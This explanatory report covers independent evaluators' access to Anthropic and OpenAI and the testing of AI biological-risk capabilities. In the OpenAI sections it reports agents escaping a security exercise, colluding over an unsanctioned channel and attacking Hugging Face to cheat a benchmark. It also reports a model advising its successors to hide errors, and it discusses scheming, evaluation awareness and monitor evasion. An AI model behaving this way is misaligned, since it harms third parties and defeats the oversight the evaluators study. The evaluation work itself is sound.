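| 2 | More information than in Tier 1 | Findings without prior approval; Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
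| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see, apart from the excluded categories | Similar to Tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in Tier 1. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Publication rights differ most between Tiers 1 and 2, because a Tier 1 evaluator needs Anthropic's permission to report an unwelcome finding.

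Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it can't do them unless Anthropic gives it access, and Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

The non-profit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the project had begun well before the embedded team arrangement and was separate from it, in a statement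 included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on training compute and efficiency, headcount, code written and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. These details come from METR passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time gathering data and running analyses for the project. In a few cases, the company withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

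METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

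METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's included newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports. An evaluator limited to released models would have found a smaller acceleration.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers told METR that AI mostly helped them and was not yet doing much research entirely on its own.

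Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. If half the time on a project went into work that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half into waiting for training runs, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

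The main estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on these than on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look more impressive. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident in that finding.

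The same day, METR released a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What Anthropic removed

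METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in two earlier cases. METR had judged those in the 2025 sabotage report reasonable, and those in the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on its conclusions. METR knew far more about Anthropic in November than in either earlier case, but readers could check much less of its reasoning.

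Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup could give others "a roadmap", which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. This argument is serious, because a detailed account of where AI helps research most would be useful to any competitor. McCandlish also acknowledged a commercial motive, and Anthropic was preparing to go public later that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't tell which motive lay behind a particular deletion.

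Readers lose more than they would in an ordinary audit. Investors never see an auditor's working papers, but they can learn roughly what the auditor checked from accounting standards. No comparable standards exist for the risk of losing control of AI. In September, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field has no settled methods for measuring this risk and can't develop standards while it relies on judgements that outsiders can't examine. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. Other experts would be especially useful for interpreting this evidence, but they can't see it.

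Anthropic's reason justifies keeping the details from competitors, but qualified readers such as a second assessor or a government body could study the full report in confidence. thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, which may help if it includes some of what METR had to leave out.

Until then, readers have more reason to believe that progress has sped up than to believe METR's account of why it did or what comes next. The acceleration estimate has a stated measure and a confidence interval, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The embedded team's publications should be better protected, since its terms allow only narrow redactions, but neither side has yet had to show what counts as narrow.

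### Bank examiners and a team of six

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside large banks on behalf of a regulator. Their daily work is fairly similar, since both spend long periods on the premises and see records that outsiders don't. But bank examiners have more authority, because a bank can't choose them or send them away, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order anything. It does have the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings usually stay confidential.

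Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says. He also expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for, but he does not address the size of the team.

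Krell is right about company-wide claims. Six people can't establish that no team at Anthropic has hidden an incident, or that safeguards work for every internal use of a model. In the acceleration project, METR spent 11 weeks on a few related questions with help from two knowledgeable insiders, and was still unsure about bottlenecks.

A small team can do much better at finding mistakes than at ruling them out, because one contradictory document can disprove a company's statement. In 2025 METR had far less access and only one formal interview, yet its questions led Anthropic to correct what it had said about training pressure. The mistakes the six find will therefore deserve more weight than their silence about everything else, and they would help readers by listing the areas they never reached. They can at least choose many of the areas they examine, which makes it harder for Anthropic to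 steer them towards its best work.

More staff would widen the coverage, and Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating METR's work would require another team with similar access, and by mid-October Anthropic had not announced any other evaluator with as much access. METR has since become one of four assessors at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the terms there fall short of employee-level access.

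## Four assessors at OpenAI and the terms each accepted

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outsiders who would work inside the company under its new programme. All four are broadly technical evaluators, and they mostly study alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and the monitoring that should catch it when it doesn't. Their skills differ, and OpenAI has agreed different questions, materials and publication rights with each.

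OpenAI made these agreements after a summer in which its AI agents attacked another company. The first outside investigation of that attack showed that a few people can read only a little in a few days.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found an unsanctioned channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It says around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code, and that agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

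The investigators were two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. OpenAI gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read every message and file in six eight-hour days, the three would each have had to get through about eight a minute.

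They used AI agents for much of the reading instead. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what AI systems are doing and aiming for when many of them work together.

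A person can check any message an agent flags, but perhaps no one has ever read the rest. The investigation also covered only one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### Apollo's case against testing only the final model

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before public release. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

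Part of the argument is that developers often use a model internally long before they release it. During that period, a model with goals its developer did not intend could start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt the training of its successor. OpenAI has published a milder example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

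Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. An evaluator can't find out from the model whether OpenAI's monitors cover every internal use, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

Apollo Research's remaining reason for wanting deeper access is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless in every test and act differently afterwards. It wants access to include the model's internals so that evaluators do not have to rely on outputs alone.

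The points about timing and company procedures are hard to dispute because they concern evidence that a finished model doesn't contain. The point about evaluation awareness is less clear-cut, because access to a model's reasoning may show that it suspects a test, but the evaluator still has to work out what it would have done otherwise. Final-checkpoint tests are still necessary, since later training can change a model's behaviour and the public gets the final version. Apollo also has an interest in its recommendation, because it provides this kind of assessment.

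Apollo Research accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than any outsider could, but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, takes different skills from building models. One outside group could develop those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become normal practice across the industry.

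### Four questions and four methods

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. Six weeks earlier, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo had listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

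- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims need different evidence. To check the claim about training, Apollo will see code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for some outputs over others. UA.News reports that the results will include rewards and any available reasoning traces. Apollo could therefore see if a model wrote that it was hiding a mistake and then received a high reward, which testers with only the finished model could not. Apollo can also query checkpoints from the middle of training, which may show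 when a behaviour first appeared.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish, because a single attempt would refute it. If Apollo checked 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, it could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow nearly 300 attempts in a million sessions. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise an attempt, so a failure to detect subversive reasoning would undermine this claim as well.

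METR has a more open-ended task. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to OpenAI's text, which thezvi quotes, METR can sample checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the monitoring records for that run. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, so it can follow up a kind of misbehaviour that nobody listed beforehand. However, its results may not apply to a model that OpenAI trained differently.

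Another METR assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitors detect dangerous behaviour. Its scope was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

Transluce will review a selection of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which the company runs after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the aim as learning how well these evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score). A model's clean results mean little if the tests are weak, and OpenAI could still release a model that had failed good tests. Infobae reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how the company uses test results in its release decisions.

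Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Its researchers will analyse models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no such white-box work by outsiders on a closed commercial model. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may do more to improve OpenAI's models than the other three assessors, but give outsiders less to rely on.

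| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert alignment or controls? | What is going wrong inside models during training? | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests work? |
| Method | Behavioural tests; review of training and internal use | Study of model internals | Searches and experiments on one training run; a separate review of monitoring | Review of OpenAI's tests, plus some of its own |
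| Staff and duration | Six people, four months | Unclear | Unclear | Team size unclear; six weeks from early December |
| Material | Code, training data, rewards, reasoning traces, checkpoints, monitoring records | Model internals and training runs | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | A handful of models, reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
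| Contact with employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance |
| Pay | Unclear | Unclear | None, under its usual policy for risk assessments | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI | Unclear | One report; possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

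Working unpaid removes one reason to be lenient, but someone else then has to fund the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that evaluators need a viable business model. Other commercial ties can matter as much as a fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, described by Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi.

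### Staff approval, interviews and attestation

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is a reasonable precaution, since AI companies worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But a company could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic. Readers could better judge how OpenAI uses it if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI had rejected and on which of the three grounds.

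The restrictions on interviews probably weaken the evidence more. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't discuss a concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

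Selected employees may still be candid, and they may be the people who know the subject best. But if they all agree with the company, Apollo can't tell whether other employees would have disagreed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

The terms, as thezvi quotes them, also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Either OpenAI must formally attest to the information, meaning officially confirm it, or Apollo must be able to establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. If the records are outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and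 explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and an attested statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. It also gives OpenAI control over anything an employee knows but nobody wrote down. Readers may learn that the company refused to confirm something but be unable to tell whether the matter was trivial.

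Employees had reason to be cautious before any of these rules took effect. In October, OpenAI fired three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson told CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

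OpenAI disputed that characterisation, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is risky.

Both accounts could be true. An employee might break company policy by sharing information with an evaluator outside an approved channel, while believing that the evaluator needed it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the three employees shared and which rules applied. Either way, OpenAI employees deciding how frankly to answer Apollo's questions will probably remember that three colleagues lost their jobs.

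### Redactions, internal models and refused requests

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is valuable but hard to enforce, since the most damaging evidence about an unreleased model is likely to be confidential. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, as METR could in its November report on Anthropic.

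Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI will see it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which oversees the company but is part of OpenAI's own governance, will receive the full findings, including any redacted from the public report.

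Another restriction may exclude the most important results. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it says the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. If OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model but missed deception in a more capable internal one, Transluce could publish only the good result. Apollo's argument for embedded evaluation rests largely on risks that arise before release, and this clause keeps findings about that period out of Transluce's public report. The lack of published results about internal models is therefore no reassurance about them. Transluce has not said whether it may publish the results once OpenAI releases the model.

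The terms do let readers learn about some of the gaps. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Transluce asked for all the transcripts from one test and received only a selection chosen by OpenAI, it might still find serious faults there, but readers would know not to take a low rate of faults as typical of the whole test.

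METR and Redwood accepted worse terms in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo Research and Transluce will be freer to explain what is missing from their reports. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement.

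### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. The standard covers the minimum conditions an evaluator needs to do credible work. For this pilot, the relevant conditions include OpenAI's approval of staff, its control over access, the lack of payment and the limits on publication. Listing these conditions lets readers see what might have influenced a finding, even a sound one.

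Using AEF-1 doesn't give Transluce any additional rights, and the standard can't override a contract that keeps results about internal models secret. AEF-1 would be most useful if all four assessors reported against it. Readers could then compare Apollo's limits on interviews with METR's, for example, without gathering them from announcements and press reports.

Evaluators also wrote the standard for their own profession. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators know which restrictions hinder their work, but the standard would be more credible if people who rely on their reports, such as insurers or regulators, had helped to write it.

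### The promise of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers say the November agreements fall far short of this. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Transluce, which has reason to present its own pilot favourably, also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

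Mother Jones found a similar gap in METR's agreement. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

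Matching each assessor's access to the question it is investigating has some merit. Transluce can judge whether a test detects deception without reading everyone's messages, and each additional person with broad access increases the risk of a leak. The argument is weaker for METR. It is looking for failures that OpenAI may not have noticed, so the company may not know which records would reveal them.

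The lack of standards explains why the parties had to negotiate, but not why OpenAI agreed to less than Altman had promised. By November, METR already had roughly employee-level access at Anthropic. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. So OpenAI had proposals and a working example to draw on. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge.

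Even with full access, assessors would face a scientific problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the settings in which researchers tested it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that results vary more when evaluators test several agents working together instead of a single model; the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents.

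By the end of November, none of the four assessors had published findings from the new programme. Transluce's six-week pilot begins in early December and should end in mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but have not settled the terms. Those terms will be an early indication of whether OpenAI is deepening access as it said it would.

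## Domain specialists and tests of biological risk

Assessors need specialists who already know the answer to judge whether a model's advice on a failed virology experiment would work. To anyone outside the field, a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one. Reading the model's transcripts, as the assessors at OpenAI will, may be enough to catch a model that writes about hiding a mistake, but it won't show whether the advice is correct. A cybersecurity tester can run an attack and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can responsibly check a biological claim by making the weapon.

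Specialists also know which steps most people get stuck on, so they can judge how much a model's help matters. Repeating textbook explanations adds little, but a model that works out why an experiment keeps failing may save a beginner months. The same knowledge helps specialists decide what to leave out of a public report, since a precise account of where a model was most useful could help an attacker.

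Even specialists can test only parts of the risk. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. Testing the whole path is very hard, so her team and others rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Two such snapshots, a written test and a laboratory trial, have left quite different impressions of how much models help.

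### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test comes from SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025 and includes virologists, machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy staff.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions, many with images, about fixing problems in complex laboratory work. Dozens of virologists with doctorates wrote the questions, and other virologists reviewed them. The writers aimed for practical problems whose answers could not be found online. Much of the test covers tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a laboratory and rarely write down.

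SecureBio released the test in 2025 with 322 questions. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in the sciences. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

Virologists can judge most individual statements correctly and still average only about one question in five, because of how the test is scored. A typical question lists several statements, and an answer earns the point only if it identifies every true one and no false ones. Someone who judged each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time would get all seven right only about 21% of the time. This scoring makes guessing almost useless, but an expert can also lose the point for a whole question over one debatable statement. Review by other virologists reduces that problem but does not remove it.

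o3 is now several generations old, so its score is history. SecureBio's second version of the test, from July 2026, has 279 questions. On the 107 that need no image, experts averaged 21.1%, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also refers to a separate SecureBio test on human pathogens.

Beam is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and modify it. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from such models was cheap and fairly easy. Developers can't enforce refusals after releasing an open-weight model, so a score from a version that answers freely is especially informative.

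### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A model that outscores most virologists on a written test can still be little use to someone who has never grown cells. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial in summer 2025 to test whether models helped beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results.

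The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Staff gave everyone goals but no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

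The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Researchers use this virus to carry genes into cells, and it is not known to cause disease.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption beforehand, core sequence | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters, core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
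| Actual result, core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Actual result, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who kept up attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

One more success among the model users would have made the two completion rates almost equal, so this comparison can't establish whether the models helped or hindered. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

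Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, which also included an opening test of measuring liquids and a final one of measuring RNA. They estimated that access to models made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given their data and assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies in that range.

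The interval makes it unlikely that models of that period more than tripled beginners' success at a typical task in these conditions. It easily includes a doubling, which would matter a great deal for a weapon, and it also includes no effect. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models helped. The researchers had not planned it in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison would have had with more successes. Multiplying the per-task figure across several tasks to get a much larger one is also not justified. For the whole core sequence, the same analysis gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

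Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

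The gap between o3's test score and these results has two plausible explanations. First, virologists wrote the test questions in technical language, and a virologist can often spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may spend a week following it. Second, the participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be partly right but can't say how much each contributed.

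The trial gives some reassurance about beginners using mid-2025 models, but much less about trained biologists, who are better placed to use the information a model provides. GPT-5 was released only two weeks before the trial ended, and none of the 2026 models existed yet. Some conditions were easier than in a real attempt, since participants had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to acquire. Others were harder, since participants couldn't study at home, ask another person for help or continue past the eighth week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

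An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. But the researchers had registered their main measure before the trial began, which would have made it difficult to replace an awkward result with a more convenient one.

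### Why a high score is hard to interpret

The trial supported a criticism made eight months earlier. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an Epoch AI review of eight developers' biological tests, Ho and Berg (2025) argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is compatible with almost any level of risk. Models had quickly reached the top of most public tests, and those tests left out many of the difficulties of real work.

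Their example was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory methods. An attacker could look up the correct method, so it isn't clear how a good score relates to risk. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it targets practical knowledge, but they were still reluctant to infer from any multiple-choice test that a model would help an amateur.

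Ho and Berg also found that developers described many of their private tests too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement on that score as a sign of significant additional risk. A fivefold improvement would be 125%, which could make sense if scores could go above 100%. Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores, although doing so would hardly have helped anyone build a weapon.

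Specialists disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work protects against misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who managed the difficult chemistry needed for a bomb. The trial gives their argument some support. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. But the later tasks produced far more failures than anyone had forecast. The protection offered by tacit knowledge evidently varies a lot from step to step, which is a reason to have specialists choose the steps to test.

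Developers can't wait for this argument to end before releasing a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out, based on its tests, that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training, so it added stronger safeguards, which it describes as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought the precaution largely justified, even though they did not believe the tests showed that models could enable amateurs. The later trial included Opus 4 and found at most a moderate effect. That doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial, and the trial's interval is still consistent with a doubling.

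### STREAM and the reporting of tests

A reporting standard called STREAM tries to solve the problem of vague descriptions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. It is a checklist for developers' public reports on chemical and biological tests. A report should say:

- which threat the test relates to, and what result would show that a model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability
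- how many questions there were, and who or what graded them
- which version of the model took the test, and with which safeguards on
- how human experts did, and who they were
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

With these details, a reader could tell whether a low score came from a model that refused to answer, or whether the "experts" were students. The timing item is especially useful because even a careful test does little good if the results arrive just before a launch.

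McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show details too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers who can't see the test questions would then at least know that a competent outsider had reviewed them.

STREAM covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could meet every item while reporting a test that any current model would pass. The standard also deals mainly with written tests and offers only preliminary guidance on studies of people. It addresses the complaint about vagueness, but someone still has to write harder tests and pay for more laboratory trials. Two of its eight authors work at SecureBio, whose tests often appear in developers' reports, and two more work at METR. They know from experience which details reports leave out, but the standard would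 also bring their organisations more work as independent readers.

### What SecureBio may see and publish

SecureBio has published rules for its own assessments. The rules build on AEF-1, the standard that Transluce is using at OpenAI. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, including its safeguards, and a helpful-only version with the safety filters off. If the access is too limited to support a conclusion, SecureBio says so in its public report.

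To check for leaks, SecureBio also keeps a held-out set of questions and compares a model's scores on those questions with its scores on the rest. Developers receive only overall results, so they can't improve a model on particular questions, and their contracts forbid them to train on any part of the tests. Some companies pay SecureBio's costs. It discloses these payments and refuses any that depend on the results.

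It has examined several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its own report on GPT-5.5. Its rules let a developer remove confidential business information from such reports, but not unfavourable findings.

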